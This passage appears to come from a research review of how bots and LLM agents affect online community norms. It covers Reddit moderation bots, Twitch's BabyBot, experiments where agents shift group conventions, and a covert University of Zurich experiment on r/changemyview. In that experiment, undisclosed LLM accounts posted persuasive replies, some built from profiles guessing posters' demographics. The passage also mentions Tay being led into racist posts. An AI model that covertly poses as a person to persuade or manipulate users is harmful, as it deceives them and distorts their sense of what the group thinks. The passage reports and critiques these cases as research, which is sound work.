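According to the press releases, bots diminished human moderators, but in the second study, moderators in larger subreddits did more. The results may differ because Safadi and colleagues examined everyone's replies, while the second study covered only moderators' comments. Both could be right if bots shift norm work from ordinary regulars to moderators. In that case, the bot on the bicycle forum would ask newcomers what they have tried, a moderator would rule on the difficult cases, and Ana, who has no official role, would have little left to do.

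Neither study tested this. If it does happen, the forum may eventually have trouble finding moderators. According to Qinglai He's dissertation, most of Reddit's moderators are users who already know their community well. Members can hardly notice Ana's good judgment if she never gets a chance to use it.

Neither study found that people simply stopped participating when bots arrived, but both contain signs of less informal contact, though these are stronger in the network study than in the moderator study.

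### What a community gains and loses

The most solid gain is some relief for moderators from tedious, unpaid and sometimes abusive work. The published version of the second study found that moderators were more likely to stay after their subreddit adopted a bot. Members may benefit too. In surveys of Reddit users, *The Impact of Governance Bots on Sense of Virtual Community* (Smith, Alam and colleagues, 2022) found that people who thought bots governed effectively also tended to feel a stronger sense of community. However, people who already like a community may simply think better of its bots.

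A bot also makes a community less dependent on a few people. If Ana does half the correcting on the forum and then leaves, members could stop expecting newcomers to say what they tried. The bot will keep asking them, and it will treat Ana's friends like everyone else, which Ana may not always have done. But the forum will still depend on whoever can edit the bot's settings.

The possible loss, which is harder to see, is that members no longer find out when the group's opinion has changed. Suppose the bicycle forum has always rejected questions about electric bicycles. When Ana enforced this by hand, each rejection gave members a chance to object. Somebody might say that half the club rides them now, a few others might agree, and Ana might give way. Now a bot removes any post containing "e-bike" before anyone reads it. Most members may have stopped minding electric bicycles years ago, but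 each of them sees no discussion of them and assumes that the others still object. They would then be misjudging one another, as the landlords in the rental survey did. The norm would survive with hardly any support because members accept all the bot's decisions.

There is no direct evidence that members argue less about a norm once a bot enforces it, and bots sometimes have the opposite effect. Wikipedia's editors argued about unsigned comments more fiercely in the week HagermanBot started signing all of them than they ever had before. But the bot was new then and people noticed it, whereas a bot that has run quietly for five years gives members much less to argue about.

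A lot depends on which rules a community delegates to bots. Few members need to renegotiate title formats every week, so for such rules the saved labour is probably worth more than the lost conversations. Members most need to keep discussing rules about quality, relevance or respect, and in 2013 and 2014 people still applied these themselves because AutoModerator couldn't. Seering (2019) wrote that users still made the vast majority of moderation decisions on Reddit, Twitch and Facebook Groups, either by hand or through bots developed independently of the platforms.

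Reddit's Rules Hub removes that technical limit, so a program may now be the first to judge whether a post was a joke or an insult, as Android Authority (2026) observes. If moderators let it remove posts outright, they would hand over the decisions that earlier bots gave them more time to make. Nobody yet knows how people respond to this, and *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) still lists the effect of changing bots on interaction between humans as a question for future research. Even if moderators reviewed the doubtful posts themselves, Ana and Ben would still miss the argument, because ordinary members can't see the moderation queue.

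## What Twitch shows about chatbots as members and examples

A program that enforces a rule can leave members like Ana with less to argue about, while one that joins the conversation might do the opposite by setting an example or giving members something to correct. Some of the most detailed research on this comes from three studies of Twitch, a live video site, that Joseph Seering led between 2017 and 2020. The studies predate LLM agents, so the bots followed fixed rules or strung words together using simple statistics.

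### Live chat and its bots

A Twitch community, called a channel, forms around a streamer who broadcasts live, usually while playing a game. Viewers type in a chatroom beside the video, and the streamer often answers them aloud. The streamer decides which bots to install and appoints moderators, who can ban people temporarily or permanently. In busy channels, several messages arrive every second. Punishment is fairly public because viewers may see a "message deleted" notice in place of the offending text.

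For *The Social Roles of Bots* (2018), Seering, Flores and colleagues collected 7.1 million messages from 125 channels over 104 hours in April 2018. The table shows how many messages an average account of each type posted per hour. Subscribers are viewers who pay about $5 a month to support a channel.

| Average audience | Bots | Moderators | Subscribers | Other viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1,879 | 6.4 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
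| 1,879 to 7,703 | 16.5 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 7,703 to 21,678 | 32.1 | 1.43 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Over 21,678 | 38.9 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The human averages are low partly because they cover all 104 hours, so someone who sent one message averages 0.01 messages an hour. There were also very few bots, and together they posted only 2% of the messages. That share is probably a better guide to how much of the chat viewers saw from bots.

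The researchers argued that bots influence the tone of a chat by posting so many messages, because viewers imitate what they see. They didn't test this, and the content of the messages makes imitation less likely. Bots answered requests for information, explained moderation, ran small games, advertised the streamer's merchandise or other accounts, and posted welcomes and stock jokes. A viewer can copy a greeting or a joke, but hardly the result of a slot-machine game. In art and music channels, nearly three-quarters of the bots' messages were about games.

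Viewers rarely talked to the bots. On a given day, fewer than one in 10,000 addressed a bot by name. Viewers also typed commands, such as "!keyboard" to find out which keyboard the streamer used, but only about once per person every 250 to 500 hours.

Bots played a larger part in punishment. Seering and colleagues couldn't see who had issued each ban, so they assumed a bot had issued any ban that came within 1.6 seconds of the message. On that assumption, bots issued about three-quarters of the bans in the analysis, and 86% in the largest channels.

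### Whose example viewers followed

The evidence on imitation comes from an earlier study, *Shaping Pro and Anti-Social Behavior on Twitch Through Moderation and Example-Setting*. Seering, Kraut and Dabbish (2017) analysed messages from roughly 600 channels in March 2016, tracking spam (messages full of capitals, symbols or Twitch's small pictures, called emotes), questions, and smiles such as ":)".

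For each message they examined, the researchers compared the ten messages before it with the ten after it. The earlier ten matter because a channel already full of spam will probably get more, whatever the next person posts. The researchers also accounted for the speed of the chat.

In an average channel, 13.7% of the ten messages after a non-spam message were spam. After a spam message, the share was 19.7%, an increase of 44%. Questions rose from 4.7% to 7.3% after a question, an increase of 55%, and smiles rose from 1.0% to 3.2% after a smile, an increase of 220%. The researchers concluded that viewers imitated smiles the most, which is true in relative terms. In absolute terms, spam increased more, with about 0.6 extra spam messages after a spam message compared with about 0.22 extra smiles after a smile.

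The increase also depended on who had posted the message.

| Who posted it | Spam | Questions | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | +68% | +76% | +333% |
| Subscriber | +46% | +45% | +237% |
| Viewer without a badge | +39% | +52% | +233% |
| Twitch Turbo member | +15% | +63% | +167% |

Moderators had the most influence on all three behaviours, while subscribers clearly had more influence than ordinary viewers only on spam. Twitch Turbo members paid for benefits across the whole site, such as fewer advertisements, and had a badge to show it. Viewers copied their spam and smiles less than anyone else's. The figure for Turbo members' questions looks high only because questions were more common after any message from them. A badge therefore seems to increase a user's influence when it shows standing in that channel, which fits Munger's results on Twitter.

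Some of this was probably not imitation. The researchers recorded the chat but not the video, so they couldn't tell whether viewers were copying one another or reacting to the same joke by the streamer. The chat averaged 4.9 messages a second, so ten messages took about two seconds, which is barely enough time to read a message and type a reply. The analysis also seems to have counted a person's own next messages, in which case someone who posted spam twice would look like one person copying another.

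Whatever the cause, the effect faded quickly. The correlation between the amounts of spam in consecutive ten-message blocks was 0.29, but it fell to 0.15 when 50 messages separated the blocks. For smiles, it fell from 0.10 to 0.03. Seering and colleagues thought a small cluster of messages was unlikely to change a channel's culture, but that repeated examples might.

### How far bans deterred repetition

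When a moderator or a bot banned the person who had posted spam, spam in the next ten messages was 13% higher than usual, compared with 47% without a ban. For questions, the increases were 34% with a ban and 55% without one. So bans weakened the effect of a bad example but didn't cancel it. Smiles fell by 10% after a ban, although moderators were presumably punishing something else in those messages.

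Seering and colleagues interpret this as deterrence: viewers saw the punishment and held back. But a ban also stops the spammer from posting again and deletes the message, so fewer people can copy it. Either effect could produce the same numbers without deterrence. Most bans came within a second of the message, so bots probably issued them. The result is therefore fairly direct evidence about bots as enforcers, whether or not viewers were deterred.

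Streamers could also restrict the whole chat, for example by making people wait between messages. These settings reduced spam by 14% to 23% but had no clear effect on friendly behaviour such as questions and smiles.

The study provides much less evidence about bots as examples, because it had no separate category for them. Some accounts with moderator badges were presumably bots, but the analysis grouped them with human moderators. A friendly bot with moderator status could be quite influential if viewers respond to the badge alone, but its smiles may have no effect if they respond to the person behind the badge. Reddit users imitate joke bots that are plainly automated, so it is plausible that Twitch viewers would imitate a bot too. An experiment could test this by having a bot post a smile at random moments, with and without a badge, and counting the smiles that follow.

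### Raising BabyBot

In *It Takes a Village*, Seering, Luria and colleagues (2020) gave a community a bot that started with no knowledge and let members raise it. The bot, BabyBot, ran in one Twitch channel for three weeks in June and July 2019, over ten streams totaling more than 30 hours. The streamer had about 1,500 followers and usually 10 to 30 viewers at a time, most of whom knew each other at least online.

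The lead researcher got the streamer's consent early in the design process and spent time observing the community. A notice in the chat introduced the bot when it arrived, and a link posted every half hour led to a page where viewers could opt out. The bot ignored messages from anyone who opted out.

BabyBot generated text with a Markov chain, a method that records which words follow which and then strings together likely sequences without understanding them. If viewers had written "this boss is huge" and "my cat is asleep", a simple Markov chain would record that either "huge" or "asleep" can follow "is", and might produce "this boss is asleep". The researchers wrote some set questions and responses for BabyBot, but the generator drew only on messages from that channel during the study.

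The bot passed through four ages.

| Age | Streams | What it posted |
|---|---|---|
| Baby | 3 | Gurgles and faces made of text; requests for food, songs or a hug |
| Toddler | 2 | Single words, short phrases and emotes |
| Adolescent | 2 | Full sentences and more open-ended questions |
| Teenager | 3 | Longer sentences |

A timer controlled the ages, so BabyBot would have grown up on schedule however badly its "parents" behaved. Only its vocabulary depended on them.

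Over the three weeks, 46 people posted 5,716 messages, and 18 of those people addressed BabyBot a total of 550 times. BabyBot posted 1,154 messages, roughly one in six of all messages in the chat, and about half of its messages were unprompted. Viewers had a far more active relationship with it than with ordinary Twitch bots, including Nightbot, which the channel used for practical chores.

Members first tested the bot, sometimes roughly. They insulted it, tried commands such as "!punch", and fed it beer and vodka. One person became notorious for teaching it bad habits, and others jokingly blamed that person for ruining the bot. Several members tried to undo the damage by teaching it manners. When it began asking questions, people generally agreed that it deserved honest answers and told off anyone who lied to it. They teased one woman who often talked to the bot, calling her its mother.

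During the bot's adolescence, members discussed whether to give it a proper name, which led them to talk about gender. They then voted to call it PeteBot. A regular bought it a subscription so it could use the channel's emotes, and members started to include it when they greeted people arriving in the chat. By the end they treated it more like a peer than a baby, though never quite as they treated each other, and the streamer asked to keep it.

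### How teaching a bot can make values explicit

Experienced members seldom explain their norms to one another because everyone already knows them. A bot that has to be taught gives them a reason to explain them. The idea came from Seering and colleagues' earlier work on chatbots as community members, in which they imagined a "novice" bot that makes beginners' mistakes and asks beginners' questions, so that a community has to work out what it wants to teach.

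On the bicycle forum, such a bot might ask why members ask newcomers what they have already tried. Ana could answer that it saves people from suggesting the same repair twice, and Ben could mention the exception for photographs. Newcomers reading the exchange would learn both the norm and the reason for it, without the embarrassment of asking.

Something like this happened when BabyBot asked, "whats a discord?" and a member gave a detailed explanation of the chat service that many Twitch communities use. The researchers went further and suggested letting members formally rebuke the bot, which could then ask what it had done wrong, but they didn't build this feature. They had also proposed an "antagonist" bot that tells offensive jokes so that members unite against it and decide what they will tolerate. That seems a much worse idea, since the jokes could hurt real people.

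The study only partly supports the idea. Members talked about what the bot should learn, but they were mostly joking, and rules for raising a pretend child don't necessarily apply to adults. Nobody surveyed members before and after the bot joined about what they expected of each other. The researchers saw no significant social change in the community, which already had settled habits and a long history.

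### Why BabyBot did not become Tay

People usually cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a warning against letting the public teach a bot. The company released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages. Seering and colleagues blame the design more than the technology. They argue that few parents would let Twitter raise their child, and that a bot is likewise safer in a community whose members know each other and care how it turns out.

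The argument is sensible, but BabyBot differed from Tay in several other ways. A list of banned words kept offensive messages out of its vocabulary. The chat was slow enough for researchers to remove messages by hand, and one of them watched the bot whenever it was running, ready to shut it down. They never had to, because nobody in the channel posted anything particularly racist, sexist or homophobic in three weeks. The study therefore didn't seriously test the safeguards or the community's ability to correct a bot that someone was determined to corrupt.

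The study also covers only one small channel, which the researchers chose partly because it was friendly. They changed the bot's features after each stream in response to what members did, which most communities couldn't arrange. Novelty could explain much of the enthusiasm over just three weeks. The text generator's weakness was also part of its appeal, since members enjoyed finding meaning in sentences that almost made sense.

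### Whether language models bear this out

No published study appears to have repeated the BabyBot experiment with a language model on Twitch or Discord, but recent work has tested parts of the idea.

The closest support comes from the Discord trial of Botender, in which members designed an LLM bot together. The system generated examples of how a proposed bot would respond in awkward situations, and members tended to agree that these examples revealed possible differences of opinion (an average rating of 5.45 out of 7). One group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing that its replies dismissed people's feelings. Another was divided over a task that mentioned religion, but accepted it once the examples showed that the bot handled the subject appropriately. So deciding how a bot should behave can lead a group to discuss its values, even when nobody pretends that the bot is a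 child. But Kuo and colleagues paid each participant $100, required daily work on proposals, and encouraged them to design for their community's norms, so ordinary members might not make the same effort.

The best-known language-model performer on Twitch is a streamer called Neuro-sama, an animated character whose speech the model generates. For *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 Neuro-sama fans, interviewed 12 fans and examined chat logs. Fans enjoyed the character's unpredictability and helped to shape the show, as BabyBot's community had done. Some paid for highlighted messages that steered the broadcast. The study doesn't show whether fans copied the character or changed how they treated each other. This is worth testing because a streamer has even more authority in a channel than a moderator.

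Language models can make a group busier. In *GCAgent*, Meng, Xie and colleagues (2026) added agents to group chats on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and reported 28.8% more messages than in chats without them. Several of the researchers worked for the platform, the count may include the agents' own messages, and the study did not measure norms.

Private group chats can develop new norms about an agent. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent that Borges built on Anthropic's model Claude and added to nine groups of friends on WhatsApp and Signal. One group became shy, another agreed to Liv only after Borges had asked each member, and some friends started a group just to try to break Liv. A friend who had shared a photograph of her baby was hurt that Liv didn't react. Groups evidently form expectations of an agent, and these differ from group to group.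 The evidence is Borges's account of two months with his own friends, plus 12 interviews. Unlike BabyBot, Liv could store the friends' messages in a memory that only Borges controlled.

A community can teach an agent only if the agent responds to correction. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put language models in simulated group chats where scripted characters followed an unstated norm and objected when the model broke it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted significantly more than the open-weight models tested. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave models a transcript and checked whether their next message fitted the group's unstated norm. Most did poorly without special instructions. When told to look for norms, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 81.6%, but several others improved little or got worse.

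Unusual norms may be harder to learn. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested whether models could learn arbitrary norms to join a group, and found that even frontier models consistently failed when they had only a memory of past events to go on. BabyBot learned its manners only from its community's chat, whereas a language model brings habits from its training, and members may pick up some of them. On the bicycle forum, an LLM agent might quickly learn that its jokes annoy people but keep writing "solved" where everyone else writes "fixed".

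## How many agents it takes to move a group's convention

If one agent on the bicycle forum kept writing "solved" where everyone else writes "fixed", the convention would probably survive, because newcomers would still see "fixed" almost everywhere. It might not survive if half the accounts were agents that wrote "solved". There may be a critical mass between these two cases, which is the smallest share of a group that can move everyone else to a new convention. Researchers have looked for it in games where players name faces or describe odd shapes, first with groups of people and more recently with groups that include LLM agents.

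### A committed quarter of the group

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment, which involved no AI. The 194 participants were recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a website paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants didn't know how large their group was and weren't paid for group-wide agreement, but every group soon settled on one name.

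The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members and failed to change the convention. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31% of the members, and at least 72% of the ordinary members switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

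A quarter of a group can win over the rest, the researchers argue, because people choose the name that their recent partners make look most rewarding, and they remember only about 12 rounds. Suppose members use whichever name they met more often in their last 12 rounds. If 15% of partners are confederates, the chance that a member met the new name in more than half of those rounds is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% are, it is about 1 in 70. Each member who switches makes the new name more common for others. At 15%, so few members switch that they soon meet the old name again and switch back, but at 25% enough switch for the new name to keep spreading.

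Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. In their model, the threshold depends on how much people remember, and earlier theories had suggested anything from 10% to 40%. The study's participants had no reason to care which name the group adopted. When the researchers gave simulated members a bias towards the old name, the threshold rose only slightly, but people can be much more attached to a real community's customs.

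The confederates also differed from most LLM agents in that they joined after the group had settled on a name and never adopted it. An ordinary agent may join while the members are still working out what to do, and it may adapt to them.

### Mixed groups describing one shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied that situation by putting participants from Chinese universities in groups of 24 with varying numbers of LLM agents. Everyone saw the same tangram, a figure made of flat geometric pieces, which could look like an animal or like nothing in particular. In each of 40 rounds, each player got a random partner, and both described the figure in one English sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning, with higher scores earning more pay.

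The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model that can interpret images. Their instructions were to earn as many points as possible, not to promote any particular description. The people knew that a partner might be an AI, but they didn't know whether there were any agents or how many.

The researchers measured agreement by comparing the meaning of each member's final sentence with everyone else's. A score of 1 would mean that all the sentences were equivalent.

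| Agents among the 24 | People | Agreement at the end | Rounds in which a person met an agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | 0 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | 5 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | 14 |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | 21 |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | 31 |

Compared with the all-human group, agreement was 8.0% higher with three agents, 23.1% lower with eight and 14.5% lower with twelve. With eighteen agents, agreement was again above the all-human level.

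The last column follows from the random pairing. Each person has 23 possible partners, so in a group with eight agents the chance of meeting one in any round is 8 ÷ 23, or about 35%. Over 40 rounds, that makes

40 × 8/23 ≈ 14 meetings with an agent,

and 26 with other people. With three agents, a person meets one about 5 times (40 × 3/23), and with eighteen, about 31 times (40 × 18/23). So even in the group that agreed least, people spent nearly two-thirds of their rounds with each other.

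### Who moved, and what they ended up writing

Members of the groups with three and eighteen agents agreed with each other about equally well, but the groups settled on very different descriptions. Chen and colleagues measured how far each player had moved by the end towards the other side's average first sentence. With three agents, the agents moved further towards the people (0.82) than the people did towards the agents (0.58), although with so few agents this difference could be chance. In the groups with eight or more agents, people moved significantly further than agents did.

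The final descriptions differed accordingly. A language model rated them for comparisons, wholeness and action, and two other models gave the same pattern.

| Final descriptions | With 3 agents | With 18 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the figure to something real (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Treat it as a whole, not as parts (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Describe an action (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Concreteness of the words (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 2.72 |
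| Ideas per ten words | 5.42 | 5.32 |

Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with eighteen. The researchers argue that geometric descriptions carry less information and would be harder for new members to pick up. However, the difference in ideas per ten words is tiny, and no new members joined to test whether the descriptions are harder to learn.

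The researchers also traced which side first spread the words that lasted. They write that agents contributed 60.7% of the final words while making up only a third of the group. This overstates the imbalance, because the score already adjusts for the size of each side, so 50% would mean agents and people contributed equally per head. A score of 60.7% means that, per head, agents used those words about one and a half times as often as people did in the first few rounds after the words appeared. On the same kind of score for ideas, agents were below 50% in that group but reached 100% in the group with eighteen agents.

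### Why agents pull in the same direction

The agents were copies of one model, so although they had not agreed on a plan, their first sentences were much more alike than the people's. Both agents and people copied their partners more in the first 20 rounds than in the last 20, but people did more of the early copying, and their habits changed more between the two halves. If one group starts out with similar habits and mostly keeps them while the other is still looking for something to agree on, the second group will do most of the changing.

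Starting with the same idea can matter more than being in the majority. Suppose the people in a group start with five equally common ideas of what the figure is, and all the agents start with a sixth. If nobody changed their mind, a person in a group with three agents would meet each human idea about 7 times in 40 rounds and the agents' idea about 5 times. With eight agents, the person would meet each human idea about 5 times and the agents' idea 14 times, so the agents' description would be by far the most familiar even though most of the person's partners were human.

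This may also explain why agreement was lowest in the middle. With eight or twelve agents, the agents' description is too common to ignore, but people still meet enough other people to keep their own ideas in use. With eighteen, people meet each other only about 9 times in 40 rounds, so their ideas have little chance to spread.

A different model shows a similar gap between people and agents. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs took turns describing tangrams so that the partner could pick the right one from a grid. Accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for pairs of people, from 56% to 99% for pairs of GPT-5 agents, and from 54% to only about 70% for mixed pairs. Pairs of people usually settled on short comparisons such as "the ice skater", while pairs of agents wrote long geometric descriptions and rarely relied on comparisons alone.

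Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to write short comparisons, as people do. Mixed pairs improved a little but still made more mistakes and reused fewer of each other's words than pairs of people did, so the agents' style was only part of the problem. The researchers think people and models may also differ in how they see the figures, which would be hard to fix with instructions.

### More stubborn, more adaptable and weaker agents

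Chen and colleagues ran three more groups with eight agents each to test whether the agents' behaviour was responsible. In one, they told the agents to keep their own wording rather than adopt their partners'. Agreement fell a further 9.6%, but the agents had much more influence on the ideas that survived.

In another group, the researchers told the agents to imitate their partners. This reduced the agents' influence on ideas, as one would expect, but did not significantly improve agreement. That is a little surprising if stubbornness had kept the groups from agreeing. Perhaps an agent that copies each partner in turn just passes on a different description every round.

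The agents in the last group ran on a much smaller model from the same family. Agreement rose to 0.725, slightly above the all-human group. The smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent from one round to the next, so people had nothing steady to move towards and mostly converged among themselves. This suggests that better models could have more influence on a group's conventions, even without being instructed to seek it. But newer models may also be better at adapting to people, and the study tested nothing more recent than Qwen2.5.

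### Copying a partner who seems to be an AI

After the game, each person reviewed nine of their own rounds, guessed whether the partner had been a human or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Their willingness was about half a point lower when they thought the partner was an AI, after adjusting for how similar the description was to their own and to the group's. They were more willing to adopt descriptions close to what the group was already writing.

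The researchers conclude that people resist copying an AI's wording but give in as it becomes normal. The resistance is plausible, and it would matter for agents that pass as people. But people's guesses about whether an AI wrote a description may not be independent of their ratings of it, since someone could guess AI because the description seemed strange and unhelpful.

In the group with eighteen agents, the reluctance reversed. People in that group agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. They seem to have gone along with wording they didn't much like because nearly every partner used it. This fits a convention that people follow only because others do, but the evidence comes from questionnaires completed by six people. The study's more direct measure of growing pressure to conform did not change significantly.

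### How much a single group can show

Each of the five main conditions had exactly one group, with 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people. The small p-values come from comparing members of these groups, who had been influencing one another for 40 rounds, so they can't show whether a second group with the same mix would have reached the same result. One persuasive person with a good idea in round 2 could have raised a whole group's score.

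The fall in agreement with eight agents is the most credible result, because the researchers in a sense repeated it. The groups with stubborn and imitating agents also had eight agents running on the same model, and both ended with low agreement. The 8% gain with three agents is much less certain. The all-human group scored 0.695, while the group with eight weak agents scored 0.725, so it is quite possible that the all-human group scored a little lower than such groups usually do. It would be premature to advise adding a few agents to help a group agree.

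The study also doesn't show at what percentage the changes happen. It included no tests between 12.5% and 33.3%, so its results neither support nor contradict the 25% threshold that Centola and colleagues found in a different situation.

The task also limits the findings, because all the groups described one neutral figure and nobody's dignity or livelihood depended on the description. The participants were probably writing in a second language, which may have made them more likely to copy an agent's fluent sentences. The similarity score may also favour geometric descriptions, because two sentences that list triangles and squares share many words even when they describe the figure differently.

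The assumption that people pair up at random is the limitation that matters most for online communities. On a forum, people mostly read the same few busy threads and return to the same acquaintances. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), a simulation study, reports that who meets whom affects how a convention tips. Members also post at different rates. Suppose the bicycle forum has 21 people who each write one comment a day and three agents that each write ten. The agents are 12.5% of the accounts but write 30 of the 51 comments, or 59%. Counting accounts would therefore understate how much of what members read comes from agents.

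### When people don't follow the agents

The naming and describing games pay people for matching their partners, but people behave quite differently when they do better by differing. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 20 choose between two roads for 40 rounds. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of players who took it. Every day, a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that others might switch to it.

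The agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 mini, gave the warning too much weight, and nearly all stayed on the crowded road. In groups without agents, people took the recommended road about half the time. That share rose to 65%, 83% and 91% in groups with 5, 10 and 15 agents. If 15 agents take one road and 5 people take the other, the trip takes the agents 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people 40. The actual averages were 80 and 44. The experiment had eight groups for each mix of people and agents, with 240 people in all, so the results don't depend on one group's outcome.

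People adapted to the agents without knowing how many there were. When agents made up 25%, 50% and 75% of a group, people estimated their share at 63%, 67% and 69% on average, respectively. Members of the bicycle forum might likewise respond to a lot of identical advice by writing something different, if that gets them thanked.

People's opinions may also be harder to change on questions of value. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed factual and value-based questions with three GPT-4o agents. When all three agents disagreed with a participant throughout, opinions changed quickly on factual questions, but by less and not as consistently on value-based ones. Some participants found the agents repetitive, suspected them of acting together and became surer of their own view. A norm of being patient with beginners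 is more like a value than a name for a shape, so the naming games may exaggerate how easily agents could change it.

In the small charity experiment by Feng and colleagues, by contrast, 8 of the 13 people whose chatbots resembled them raised their donation after the discussion, compared with 4 of the other 16. People with similar chatbots also reported more peer pressure. One of them said, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same." But everyone faced five chatbots, so the experiment can't show whether two would have been enough or ten would have had a stronger effect.

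### Conventions among agents alone

Experiments without people are easy to repeat, and they show how much a critical mass can vary. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a naming game with groups of 24 agents, using three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. In each round, two agents each chose a letter and gained points if they matched. Every group settled on one letter, even though the agents remembered only their last five rounds and their instructions didn't mention a wider group.

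The groups also had preferences that their individual members did not. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent with no memory was about equally likely to choose Q or M, but groups of them tended to settle on M. The preference came from how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this added up as the agents kept meeting. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed which convention a group would favour.

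The researchers next added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter they liked less even without these agents. If the threshold can vary this much for a choice between two letters, it seems unlikely that one percentage would be safe for every community. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat the agents as stand-ins for people, so their figures aren't estimates of what would happen in a human group.

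Some critics doubt that the agents were developing conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the game's instructions and asked what they recognised. Most identified a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. The agents might therefore have been reproducing research from their training data.

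Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models took the task for a game between two players. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Agents repeating a known outcome would also not have given way to a committed minority. This is a good argument that the agents were responding to one another, but it doesn't make them a better guide to people, because most people haven't read the literature on coordination games that the models were trained on.

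Group size may also matter, so it is risky to apply results from 24 agents to thousands. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the effects were not proportional to group size and differed between models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that the majority's influence on each agent stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups increased from 20 agents to 500.

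Two studies used games in which agents chose how much to give to a common pot. In one, Muralidharan and colleagues replaced 4 of the 12 agents in a group with newcomers whose norm was to give only half as much. Although a third of the group is well over the 25% that was enough for confederates to change a convention, the newcomers had largely adopted the group's norm within five rounds, especially if it had been in place for 20 rounds instead of 10. Unlike confederates, these agents could change their norm. The result is a reason to test whether long-established norms also protect human groups from such changes, but it is not evidence that they do.

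Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, added agents that always gave everything they had. In groups of ten without them, contributions fell over ten rounds. One such agent stopped the fall, and with two, contributions rose. The researchers then put each of the other agents into a single round with nine strangers. Earlier play with generous agents made no detectable difference to what they gave in that round, so the generous agents had changed the others' behaviour but apparently left no lasting norm.

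The same could be true of people. Members of the bicycle forum who start writing "solved" because the agents do might go back to "fixed" a week after the agents leave, or they might keep "solved" for years because by then everyone expects it. None of the experiments with mixed groups tested this by removing the agents.

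## What undisclosed agents do to a community's trust and norms

The people in the tangram groups knew that a partner might be an AI, but members of an online community usually assume that an account belongs to a person unless something suggests otherwise. An undisclosed agent takes advantage of this assumption. While the deception works, members can misjudge how common a view or habit is. Once they suspect deception, they may treat one another differently, including people who have deceived nobody.

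Suppose 40 members of the bicycle forum discuss whether to allow questions about electric bicycles, and 12 of them object. An operator then adds 20 accounts that also object. Readers now see objections from 32 of 60 accounts, or 53%, although only 30% of the members object. Someone who used to answer such questions may stop, believing that most of the forum disapproves. If members find out about the added accounts, they can correct the count, but they may also start to doubt that the 12 members who objected were sincere.

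### The experiment on r/changemyview

The best-known case comes from r/changemyview, a subreddit of almost 4 million users who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Every direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the view. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". The rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-generated text.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted replies written by language models, without disclosing this. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* gives a reported total of more than 1,700 comments, so the accounts presumably commented more than once on some posts.

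The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would match the subreddit's style and unwritten norms. The results cover only 478 posts, because users had since deleted the rest.

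| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Direct replies by people, for comparison | 3% | 2–3% |

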